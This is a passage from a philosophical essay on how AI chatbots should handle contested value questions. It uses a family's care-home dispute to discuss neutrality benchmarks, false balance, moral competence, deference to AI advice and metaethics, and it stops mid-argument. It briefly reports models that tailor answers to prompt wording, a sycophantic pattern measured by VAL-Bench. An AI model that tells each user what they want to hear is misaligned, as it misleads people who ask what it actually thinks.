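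Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and GPT-4o scored 25. A model after only the first stage of training scored 7, because it supplied whatever explanation the prompt asked for. Refusals explain part of Claude Haiku 3.5's score of 69, since that model refused in 30% of its replies. They don't explain Sonnet 4's lead, because it refused in only 7% of its replies and would still score about 69 if every pair containing a refusal were left out. Sonnet 4 also said in 24% of its replies that it lacked the information to answer, which can raise the score when it happens on both sides of a pair.

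Whether a low score is a fault depends on what the user asked for. Someone who requests a persuasive essay knows it will be one-sided, but someone who asks what the chatbot believes is misled if the answer switches between "she should stay" and "she should move" depending on the wording. The researchers had also instructed the models to answer honestly. So VAL-Bench probably measures sycophancy more than fairness, and a good model could do well on both tests by writing Ana and Ben each a strong essay on request and giving them the same answer when they ask what it thinks. A model that declined both times to say what it thinks would also pass.

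### Neutral answers and partial judges

A model that discusses a question even-handedly may still favour one side when asked to judge it. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models about 900 divisive questions, each with two possible answers. The questions include moral dilemmas, such as whether one patient should undergo a paralysing procedure to save four others from paralysis, and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded. Where the researchers had records of people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had been chosen more than 70% of the time.

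Each model worked in three roles. As an answerer, it could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As a judge, it read a short argument for each side, written by another copy of itself, and either scored the two separately or compared them, with a tie allowed. In a debate, two copies argued opposite sides for three rounds and a third decided the outcome. The models were fairly neutral as answerers, but they took sides much more often as judges and in debates.

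However, the neutrality of the open answers depended on the prompt. When Radharapu and colleagues left out the option of calling a question debatable, GPT-4o often picked a side. A judge that prefers one argument may also be rewarding better writing, since the prompts asked about qualities such as accuracy and depth. The judges became extremely neutral when given one-word answers with no argument to assess. But the judges of debates tended to keep their initial position whatever the debaters argued, which looks more like a leaning of their own.

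The result matters because developers use models as judges in training, as in constitutional AI. If the judge scores arguments for safety higher, training could lead a chatbot to favour moving Ana's mother, even though the judge would answer Ana's question neutrally. The tests of even-handedness also rely on model graders. Comparing the quality of two essays is easier than deciding who is right, and Anthropic repeated its grading with a model from OpenAI. However, that check would not reveal a leaning that the graders share.

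### Deciding what is contested

Deciding which questions get a balanced answer is itself a value judgement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the Model Spec "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral". The post's examples include the Spec's rules against praising violent extremism and demeaning protected groups, and its model answer to the question of whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved reply begins "Absolutely!" and adds that how to celebrate is a personal choice. Most Americans would find this unobjectionable, but a Native American who regards the day as one of mourning might think the question deserved a balanced answer.

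Anthropic's test is whether reasonable and informed people disagree, so its result depends on who counts as reasonable. Two centuries ago, it would have classed slavery as contested in much of the world. A numerical rule such as the 70% limit looks more objective, but its result depends on who answers, and a majority can be wrong. A developer could avoid deciding which questions are contested by offering balance on all of them, but it would then have to present the case for slavery as one of two respectable views.

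Even when a question counts as contested, the model still has to choose what to include in its answer. OpenAI's 2025 Spec asked for "important context", and TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* objects that it is naive or disingenuous to think anyone can separate that context from the controversy. A chatbot that tells Ana about hip fractures but leaves out loneliness in care homes has influenced her without stating an opinion. Overton pluralism has the same difficulty, since someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

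### False balance

It is misleading to present two sides as equal when the evidence strongly supports one of them. Benchmarks can encourage this. The question set used by Radharapu and colleagues treats "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" as a question on which a neutral answer is appropriate. Believers and sceptics disagree about it, but a neutral answer would fail a student who asks what the historical and genetic evidence shows. VAL-Bench's issues include the fear that a particle accelerator might create a dangerous black hole. Physicists have examined this fear and rejected it, yet a model could get full marks by treating the danger as an open question in both replies.

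The first Model Spec, published in 2024, was more deferential to users' views than later versions. Its rule was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In its example, a user thought the earth was flat, and the model told them that the scientific consensus was otherwise. When the user insisted, the model replied that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary published at the time, argued against merely presenting both sides and for separating facts from values.

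Separating facts from values answers most of the objection. In the family's case, a chatbot should state the risks of a fall plainly, without balancing the figures against anyone's hunch, and be even-handed about how much those risks should count against the mother's wish. This is harder when a dispute mixes facts and values. "Care homes make people miserable" is partly a claim about measurable things, such as depression and loneliness, and partly about what makes a life go well. Some value questions may also have answers, in which case balance about them would be as misleading as balance about the shape of the earth.

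### Approximate neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) concede the main objection to neutrality, that some viewpoint always gets in because people choose the training data, the raters and the rules. They argue that developers can still come closer to neutrality, and they describe eight techniques for doing so. Some apply to a single reply, such as presenting several reasonable views or telling the user that an answer is one-sided. Others apply to a whole system, such as disclosing how the developer built it. The last is to keep a variety of models available so that no single model's leaning dominates.

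This is a good reply to anyone who argues that developers needn't try to be neutral because perfect neutrality is impossible. "Moving her to a care home" is more neutral than "putting her away", and one can see this without a complete theory of neutrality. The paired tests also rely on comparison, since a model that writes Ana two pages and Ben two sentences has clearly done worse than one that writes them a page each.

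These techniques have drawbacks. Refusing to discuss a question avoids stating a side, but it leaves Ana without help and tends to favour whatever happens if nobody acts, which here means her mother stays. Labelling an answer as one-sided only helps if the developer has noticed the leaning. Variety among models protects the public as a whole, but Ana will probably ask only one chatbot, and may well pick the one that tends to agree with her.

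## Doubts that AI systems understand value disputes

The approaches described so far all need a chatbot that can recognise what Ana and Ben are arguing about. Otherwise, it cannot weigh their arguments, draft a compromise or put each side's case well. Some critics doubt that AI systems can do this. They argue that a system without feelings misses part of what matters, and that language models imitate moral reasoning instead of doing it. They also argue that people shouldn't accept a moral conclusion just because a machine states it, however capable the machine is. These arguments are independent, so answering one may not answer the others.

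### Emotion

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) note in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that many philosophers believe computers can't make moral judgements, because they think doing so requires experiences such as joy and suffering. Suppose Ana and Ben's father died in the house, and Ana had promised him their mother would never have to leave it. Ana feels guilty when she reads the care home's brochure, and Ben feels resentful when she calls the house a hazard. On this view, a chatbot that has never felt guilt or resentment is missing something about the family's choice.

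Sentimentalism, the theory that moral judgement depends on feeling, supports doubts that AI systems understand value disputes. Hume thought that someone who studied the facts of a murder would find its wrongness only when they noticed their own disapproval. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard proposed that to think an act wrong is, roughly, to think it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry. A sceptic can add that someone who had never felt guilt could use the word "wrong" correctly without fully grasping it.

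Perceptual theories, such as the one Christine Tappolet defends in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), treat emotions as a way of detecting value. Fear presents a dog as dangerous, much as sight presents it as brown. Likewise, Ana's guilt presents the move as a betrayal, and her grief presents the sale of the house as a loss. Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) illustrates what resentment detects. Having one's hand trodden on may hurt just as much when it is done by accident as when it is done out of contempt, but people resent the contempt.

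Research on brain damage gives the argument some support. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who had lost much of their emotional response after injury to an area behind the forehead. They did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions in their own lives. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) found that six patients with similar injuries were unusually willing to endorse pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people.

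Whether those patients were missing something depends on whether pushing the man is wrong. The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene think that people's reluctance to push him is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. In a 2009 experiment by Greene and colleagues, about twice as many people approved of using a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor as approved of pushing him by hand, although he dies for the same purpose either way. Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy leads us to favour people who are near and similar to us, and to give little weight to how many people are affected. Ana may be especially afraid of falls because a neighbour broke her hip last month, which doesn't change her mother's risk. Ben may be defending his mother's wishes partly because he feels bad about rarely visiting.

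Defenders of emotion can accept that emotions sometimes mislead people, as in these examples. Eyesight produces illusions too, and people correct them by looking again. The examples show that people should check their emotions, but not that a good judge could do without them.

A better answer to the sceptic is that a system can model what emotions respond to without having them, as a smoke alarm detects smoke without smelling it. Guilt may draw Ana's attention to her promise, but the promise is a fact about the case, and a model that has learned from many accounts of promises, deathbeds and regret can point out that it matters. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best models now appear to have the moral perception that once seemed inconceivable in a machine. Readers also find sympathy in text from systems that presumably feel none. In *ChatGPT's advice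 is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), 404 people each read one of 50 published dilemmas with replies from ChatGPT and a columnist, and they rated ChatGPT's as more empathetic.

This answer has two limits. People may feel uneasy about a new situation before anyone can say why, and a system that relies on their writing cannot detect that unease until they put it into words. A chatbot also receives only what Ana types. If she leaves out the promise, a friend might still notice her hesitation and ask about it. Later systems may overcome the second limit by listening and watching, but the first would remain for any system that learns about feelings only from other people's reports.

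The answer also does not address the stronger claim that nobody can fully grasp "wrong" without having felt guilt. If this is true, it applies to every AI without feelings, however capable. Such an AI could still give useful advice, just as a colour-blind person with a colour meter can tell someone which paints match.

### The facsimile problem

Another doubt is whether language models respond to the relevant facts at all. In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating moral competence in language models. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained to his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

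The facsimile problem is that a model can perform well by imitating moral reasoning it does not understand. Models have learned from well-known dilemmas and the commentary on them. If Ana asks about her mother, a chatbot may tell her to balance safety against independence because writers on elderly parents usually give that advice. The advice would sound sensible even if her description had not affected it. Flechtner sees the same danger when several models deliberate together, since respectful and well-justified talk can be mistaken for reasoning.

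The distinction matters most in unfamiliar cases. A system that responds to the right considerations should handle a new combination of them, whereas one that repeats familiar patterns may fail without warning. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) describe this failure in Delphi, an earlier system trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements. Delphi labelled torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but "okay" if other people didn't see it, and genocide wrong, but "okay" if it created jobs.

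Haas and colleagues propose tests that would be harder to pass by imitation. One would use questions that models cannot have seen and that work against their skill at guessing the expected answer. The roadmap's example is a case of artificial insemination in which, as UAB Reporter puts it, a father becomes his own half-brother. A model that matches patterns might produce stock remarks about incest, which may have little to do with the case.

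Another test is to alter one detail of a case at a time. Some changes should affect the advice and others should not. For the family, they might include these:

| Change | Should it affect the advice? |
|---|---|
| The mother no longer understands the risk | Yes |
| A daily carer becomes affordable | Yes |
| Ana asks on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | No |
| Ana asks for one word instead of a paragraph | Only its length |

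The last row concerns what the researchers call brittleness. They cite a study in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply in their own words. If a person recommended moving when asked in one format and staying when asked in the other, they would not seem to have a reason for either recommendation.

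Even identical wording can produce different answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes putting two dilemmas to two OpenAI models, both now old, 1,000 times each. When asked whether to pull a lever to divert a trolley, GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. The reasoning model o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time. But when asked whether to push a man off a footbridge, o1-mini answered yes in 40.1% of replies and no in 19.4%, and refused to answer in 33.1%. Its near-perfect consistency on the first dilemma therefore doesn't show a settled view about sacrificing one person for several, and it may have learned the usual answer to a famous question.

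In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on evaluation and found that they focused mainly on whether models' verdicts matched people's, rather than on the models' reasons. The three researchers would instead test whether the reasoning is good and consistent and whether the conclusion is reasonable. In the family's case, good arguments for moving and for staying could both pass such a test, while a verdict test would fail one of them.

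Models have done less well when researchers made them find the relevant facts for themselves. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that the usual scenarios already highlight the moral features. On scenarios of that kind, the models they tested generally reasoned better than people without training in ethics. But when the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. Ana's real message to a chatbot would be more like the second kind, with her promise to her father mentioned among details such as the bus timetable and the cost of a stair rail.

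A competent model can also score poorly because of how it is tested. RIET Lab, a research group, ran a small test of whether twelve leading models could apply a moral principle to a case. Follow-up experiments suggested that the output format and the framing of the task caused a large share of the low scores. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) examines the pessimistic conclusions of recent research, including a benchmark in which people wrote detailed marking criteria for 1,000 cases. How well current models reason about morality is therefore still in dispute.

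Haas and colleagues also point out that moral norms vary between cultures, so a consideration that is decisive in one place may count for little in another. Some families would regard the mother's own wish as the main issue, while others would think it the children's duty to decide. Even cleverly designed questions cannot remove this difficulty, and the roadmap suggests that a worldwide effort may be needed to develop separate tests for different cultures.

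May thinks that no current system has moral competence but that future ones might, so he intends the facsimile problem as a doubt about today's systems. Competence in his sense consists in responding to the right considerations, so a system that did so reliably in new cases would have it, whether or not it was conscious. This is a reply to sceptics who would insist that even a system that passed every test was only imitating. Schuster and Kilov want evidence that the reasons a system gives actually guide its decisions, and they point out that researchers can inspect and alter an AI's internal processes in ways they cannot with a human mind.

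### Taking a moral conclusion on trust

Even if a chatbot passed all these tests, Ana might be wrong to move her mother just because it told her to. Few people would object if she took a specialist's word that the risk at home is 30%. But most would find it odd if she said, "I can't see why safety matters more than what Mum wants, but I'm told it does."

Sarah McGrath examined this difference in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). Pure moral deference means taking someone else's word about what is right for reasons other than ignorance of the nonmoral facts. Alison Hills discussed a similar case the same year in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes her friend.

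Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks Eleanor lacks understanding. Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and drawing the right conclusion in similar cases. If Ana had only the chatbot's verdict and her mother's risk then fell to 15%, she wouldn't know whether the verdict still held. Hills also thinks that acting well requires acting for the right reasons. Ana could do the right thing because the chatbot said so, but she wouldn't be acting for the reasons that made it right.

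Other philosophers defend some deference. Paulina Sliwa points out that people often ask a friend what to do when they know that anger or self-interest is clouding their judgement, and this seems sensible. David Enoch argues that if someone else is more likely to be right, refusing to defer exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged. If Ana insisted on thinking for herself and made a mistake, the mother would suffer for it. In an emergency, or when Ana knows she is too exhausted to judge, that risk could outweigh the value of understanding.

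The objection to deference applies only to accepting a verdict without the reasons for it, whether the verdict comes from a priest, a philosopher, a friend or any AI, however good. If a chatbot explains why the promise to her father might matter, and Ana sees the point, she can act on that reason as her own.

### Justification and legitimacy

Enoch's defence works only if Ana has good reason to think the adviser is more likely to be right. Schuster and Kilov argue that nobody has good reason to think this of today's AI systems on questions where reasonable people disagree. They are mainly concerned with systems that make decisions across a whole society, such as who gets an organ transplant. People who disagree with a decision can have two kinds of reason to accept it. They may have evidence that whoever made it knows better, as passengers do with a pilot. Or they may accept the procedure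 as democratically legitimate, as voters do after losing an election.

MedEthEx, an early attempt to supply the first kind of reason, was a program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It could at best predict what that ethicist would say, and it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Choosing the better ethicist is difficult. A biopsy can show which of two dermatologists is right about a mole, but Schuster and Kilov cite McGrath's point that moral disagreements often allow no such check, and moral experts have no consensus to rely on.

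Developers could instead use many ordinary people's judgements. The Condorcet jury theorem gives a reason to expect this to work. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because scattered errors are outvoted. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, so pooling judgements reinforces errors that people share.

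Schuster and Kilov compare this with face recognition. A system trained on many clear, correctly labelled photographs of Barack Obama can recognise him in a blurred one. But it may fail to recognise Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, even in a clear photograph if few of the people labelling the photographs know him. Developers can discover this by testing the system on photographs whose subject they know. A moral dispute might be like the blurred photograph of Obama, where lessons from easier cases carry over, or like the photograph of Rudd, where they may not. Without an independent check, nobody can tell which. If most people in a society undervalue the old, a system that learned from them would probably recommend moving Ana's mother too readily, and its performance on easy cases would not reveal the problem.

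The methods also fail to supply political reasons. In a referendum on whether a history of drug abuse should affect someone's place in the organ transplant queue, people can debate a stated policy and know what their vote means. People who label cases for an AI system do not discuss a policy, because the policy does not exist until training ends. Even then, nobody can trace how a given label affected it. RLHF has the same faults.

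Constitutional AI does better because people can debate and vote on its principles. But training then turns those principles into behaviour in ways the voters cannot foresee. Schuster and Kilov imagine citizens who adopt principles for a system that advises judges on sentencing, including the common good and the needs of marginalised communities. The system then recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences, a result the citizens never chose, perhaps because it has learned to put the first principle above the second.

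The argument about justification is strong, but it applies to humans as well as machines. Ana has no independent check on a human ethicist's verdicts either, so the argument gives her no reason to prefer the ethicist. The argument about legitimacy matters less for a chatbot whose advice she can ignore. It would matter a great deal if a health service used the same model to allocate places in care homes. Even then, an elected parliament could authorise and supervise the system, much as it does with civil servants.

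People accept many decisions by unelected officials because elected bodies oversee them and because the officials can give reasons that others can contest. Schuster and Kilov recommend holding AI systems to similar conditions. Their criticisms of RLHF and constitutional AI therefore concern today's methods and could become outdated. But any AI would still lack an independent check on its moral answers unless somebody finds one. A more capable model would also not gain legitimacy from its capability, because legitimacy depends on institutions.

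### What readers' ratings can show

Readers seem to think well of AI moral advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues tested this in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments from an earlier version of the paper. In one, 501 American adults rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than explanations by other people.

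In the other experiment, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, while ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. According to Scientific American, the preprint claimed that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine that such findings should be treated with some skepticism.

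Writing style is one possible explanation. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had earlier asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by GPT-4 and by people. The participants did not know which were which, and they rated GPT-4's higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to how the answers were written. Some of the dilemmas that Dillion and colleagues used also came from the period covered by their model's training data, so that data may have included some of Appiah's columns.

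Meincke and colleagues tested a GPT-4 model on 20 of Appiah's dilemmas, all published after the model's release, and gave it a sample of his writing to imitate. They also recruited 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Readers preferred the model's advice in 57% of direct comparisons overall. The experts preferred it in 55.5%, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. The good ratings are therefore probably not just a product of style, memorised columns or inexpert readers.

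High ratings still don't resolve the sceptics' doubts, because a good imitation of moral reasoning would also earn them. For a model trained with RLHF, asking raters what they prefer also comes close to repeating the training. Ratings of single replies don't show whether the advice would change if the mother no longer understood the risk, or stay the same if Ana asked on another day. And if most readers share a prejudice, advice that reflects it will seem correct to them.

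The ratings suggest that a system does not need feelings to write about a moral problem in ways that people find useful. This counts against the claim that a system without feelings must miss what matters, although readers may miss it too. The ratings have no bearing on whether a system's decisions would be legitimate, because people can admire advice from someone who has no right to decide for them.

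People can rate an AI's advice highly without wanting to defer to it. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues showed some participants only the dilemmas and asked whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT, and 72.6% chose the human. Among participants who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. Those who read the advice could judge the reasons for themselves, which is how Hills's argument allows people to use an adviser.

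## Whether value disputes have right answers

Supporters of these views often disagree about whether there is a right answer for an AI system to find. If Ana or Ben is mistaken about what they owe their mother, a system that reasons well might discover which one. If neither is, there may be nothing to discover, and a vote or a balanced account looks more suitable. Philosophers have not settled the question. In the 2009 survey that Chalmers reports, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them, while 28% rejected or leaned against it.

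### The argument from disagreement

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that disagreement is evidence against moral facts. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods and between groups within one society. This could be because most people perceive moral facts badly, but Mackie thought it more plausible that people approve of whatever way of life they already take part in. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than having adopted it because they saw that it was right. Similarly, people may see moving a parent into a care home as abandonment where adult children usually live with their parents, and as normal where children move away for work. If the two ways of life explain the two opinions, moral facts aren't needed to explain them.

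Mackie concluded that "she ought to move" and "she ought to stay" are both false, because each would be true only if there were an objective requirement, and he thought there were none. He based this view on disagreement about values and also on the argument that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe.

Realists reply with other explanations of moral disagreement that are compatible with moral facts. Some moral disputes are really about non-moral facts. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes rest on mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Bias explains more of them. Slave owners had a lot of money at stake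 in believing that slavery was permissible, and people rarely have so much at stake in a question about physics.

Realists add that experts disagree in other fields too. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, even though it was true all along. Mackie answered that scientists disagree because they draw conclusions from inadequate evidence, and he did not think moral disagreement arose this way. Evidence from the sea floor ended the dispute about the continents, but Ana and Ben already agree on the evidence.

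The realist does better to compare moral disagreement with disagreement in philosophy. Informed philosophers have long disagreed about whether there are moral facts, and Mackie thought that question had a right answer. So he could not consistently hold that lasting disagreement among informed people always means there is no fact. He could still say that people's ways of life explain their moral opinions better than moral facts do. The strength of that argument depends on how much moral disagreement would remain if people shared all their other beliefs and had nothing to gain, which nobody has been able to observe.

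Robinson points out that disagreement can make high confidence in a moral claim irrational even if there are moral facts. She adds that it may not affect people and machines equally. If people have some direct grasp of moral truth, Ana might be entitled to keep her view when she learns that Ben disagrees. An AI system that learns about morality only from people's opinions would have more reason to be uncertain when those opinions conflict.

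### Faultless disagreement

A faultless disagreement is one in which neither party has made a mistake. Many people think disagreements about taste are like this. If Ana says liquorice is delicious and Ben says it isn't, it seems odd to ask which of them is wrong.

In *Faultless Disagreement*, the philosopher Max Kölbel (2004) considered a short argument that two people cannot disagree without one of them being mistaken. Suppose Ana believes that their mother ought to move and Ben denies it. Either she ought to move, and Ben is mistaken, or it is not the case that she ought to, and Ana is mistaken.

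One answer is that each of them is describing their own standards. Ana means "by my standards, she ought to move", and Ben means "by my standards, she ought not to". Their claims can then both be true, but they no longer disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not".

Kölbel made truth relative to a perspective so that Ana and Ben still disagree. Ana accepts a claim that Ben rejects, and the claim is true in her perspective and false in his. On this view, a person makes a mistake only by believing something untrue in their own perspective, so Ben hasn't necessarily made a mistake just because his belief is false in Ana's.

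John MacFarlane developed a related theory in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), in which the truth of some claims depends on the standards of whoever is assessing them. The theory explains why people who change their minds usually take such claims back and say they were wrong. Suppose Ana comes to agree with Ben next year. If her earlier claim had only described her standards at the time, she could still say it was true. On MacFarlane's theory she should take it back, because she now assesses it by her new standards.

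Under this kind of relativism, a person's view can still be wrong by their own standards. Ana's could be, for instance, if she would never let doctors operate on an unwilling neighbour and can find no relevant difference between the two cases. So Ben can still argue with her, as long as he starts from something she accepts.

The view that value judgments are true only relative to someone's standards is much less attractive for cruelty than for the taste of liquorice. If someone's standards permitted torture for fun, he would be correct, by those standards, to call it acceptable. The rest of us could correctly say that he was wrong by ours, and could stop him. But most people who call torture wrong mean more than that it violates their own standards.

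Relativists also have to say whose standards count. Robinson notes that if a culture sets the standards, two members of the same culture can disagree about a moral fact, while members of different cultures may both be right. Ana and Ben grew up in the same family, so on this view one of them could be wrong about what their culture requires.

A chatbot that accepted relativism might use Ana's standards to tell her that moving her mother is right, and Ben's standards to tell him that it is wrong. Nobody could distinguish this from sycophancy unless the chatbot said whose standards it was using.

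### Options on a par

Perhaps neither option is better. Chang (2002) argued in *The possibility of parity* that two comparable options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". One of her examples is a choice between careers in investment banking and interior design. Each career is better in some respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

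The small-improvement argument shows why "equally good" may be the wrong description. Suppose the family has weighed everything, and neither living at home nor living in the care home seems better for the mother. Then the care home offers her a room overlooking the garden.

1. Home is neither better nor worse than the care home.
2. The care home with the garden room is slightly better than the care home without it.
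3. The care home with the garden room is still not better than home.
4. If home and the care home were equally good, any improvement to the care home would make it better than home, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.

The third step matters most. If two options were equally good, a small improvement to one would decide between them, but few families would think a view of the garden settles where their mother should live.

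Parity requires more than the lack of a common unit of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes someone for whom oatmeal is clearly a better breakfast than cereal, though it is impossible to say how much better. The two options are not on a par, because oatmeal is better.

The argument does not establish parity by itself, because other explanations are possible. One option might be better without anyone knowing which. It might be vague which is better, as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Or the two might be impossible to compare. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination, which rejects each of these explanations.

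Chang's *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* gives two arguments that hard cases are not vague cases. One is that people can settle a vague case by stipulation, but not a hard one. If they decide to call a man with thinning hair bald, nothing remains to be found out. But if Ana stipulated that "better" means "safer", the question of where her mother should live would still be open.

The other argument concerns a series of choices. Suppose the mother gives up the garden room to go home, then changes her mind and returns to find only an ordinary room left. At each step neither option was better than the other, but she has ended up with a worse room than she started with. Chang thinks such a series can be rational in a hard case, because people may change direction even if it leaves them worse off, but that it could not be rational if the case were one of vagueness.

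Chang's argument against incomparability starts from a care home so bad that living at home is plainly better. A series of tiny improvements could turn it into the good care home the family is considering. Chang holds that, in suitable cases, one small improvement cannot make two comparable options incomparable. If so, the good care home is still comparable with living at home. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never destroys a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Boot also rejects the principle about small differences. Parity is a minority view, and Chang herself says that most philosophers who write about hard cases explain them by indeterminacy, usually vagueness.

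If the family's options are on a par, Ana and Ben are both wrong to claim that one is better, though it would be reasonable to choose either. This differs from faultless disagreement, in which neither person has made a mistake. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that people may toss a coin when they don't know which option is better, can't compare the options or face a vague question, but never in a hard choice like this one. Elsewhere she argues that a person can commit to an option and so give themselves a reason for it. The mother could commit to living in her own house and accept the risk that goes with it. Before she did so, a chatbot would be wrong to say that either option was better.

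Many AI systems choose by giving each option a number. Any two numbers are equal or one is greater, so a single score cannot represent parity. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents designed to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify hard choices, and that having a human supervise them is not enough in many settings. Chang wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and then bring people in.

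Value disputes in which neither option is better are a serious problem for a system that allocates care-home places by maximising a score, but less of one for a chatbot. The reward model used in RLHF scores the chatbot's replies, not the options those replies discuss, so a reply that says neither option is better can still get the highest score.

### Whether good reasoners would agree

Forethought suggests that anyone who finds talk of moral facts confusing can ask about convergence instead. Under good conditions, would humans, aliens and AI systems with very different starting values reach the same moral views, or would only those with similar starting values do so?

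MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even humans would converge on the same values. People agree today that health is good, partly because it helps with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support hospitals. But with far more advanced technology, the person who values pleasure might want to create lives of undifferentiated bliss, which the other could regard as nearly worthless.

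People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two walkers who start from the same place. After 10 metres they are still close together, whichever directions they take, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction puts them far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse also show that if two people's views wander at random and independently, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for 100 times as long leaves them about 10 times as far apart.

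The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place, but a realist would say that good reasons draw people towards the same moral views. AI systems could help this happen by correcting factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to help, but not enough to bring everyone into agreement. People would still differ over how much weight to give their first intuitions, how much to value a simple theory and which arguments they find persuasive. They might also choose AI advisers that already share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers.

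Realism also would not guarantee agreement in practice. The true moral view might seem so alien to most people that they would refuse to learn it, or would accept it but not act on it. People can also converge for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would come to agree about everything important. But MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, which is a very demanding standard. Ana and Ben only need to agree about one case. People with different theories often agree about a single case, as the philosophers in Chalmers's survey did about the runaway trolley. So the essay does not show that the siblings would still disagree after long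 reflection.

In a comment on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their essay, OscarD made a more hopeful argument. Most people may never search for moral truth, but the few who do could influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse replied that this works if better moral views are also more persuasive on average, but that worse ones may spread more easily. OscarD thought that some push towards truth would remain as long as a view's persuasiveness was unrelated to its truth. The argument fails if false views are systematically more persuasive, and it also requires that the searchers can recognise the truth when they find it.

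Moorhouse sees no strong reason why AI systems could not reason morally as people do. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* he says training them to do so is difficult because people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. This also makes agreement between AI systems hard to interpret. If five chatbots all advised moving the mother, that might be because their developers had trained them on much the same writing. Their agreement would mean more if they had been trained very differently and their reasons changed the minds of people who had opposed the move.

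### Designing without knowing

Developers have to build chatbots before philosophers settle whether value disputes have right answers. The accounts imply different things about Ana and Ben and suggest different ways to help them.

| Account | Who is mistaken? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, with one better option | Ana or Ben | Finding out which |
| Mackie's view | Both, in thinking there is an objective requirement | An arrangement they can live with |
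| Relativism | Perhaps neither | Saying whose standards an answer uses |
| Parity | Both, in thinking one option is better | Committing to one of two good options |

It may seem that a developer who can't tell which account is true should choose a compromise, because a compromise needs no moral facts. Robinson sets out this argument in four steps:

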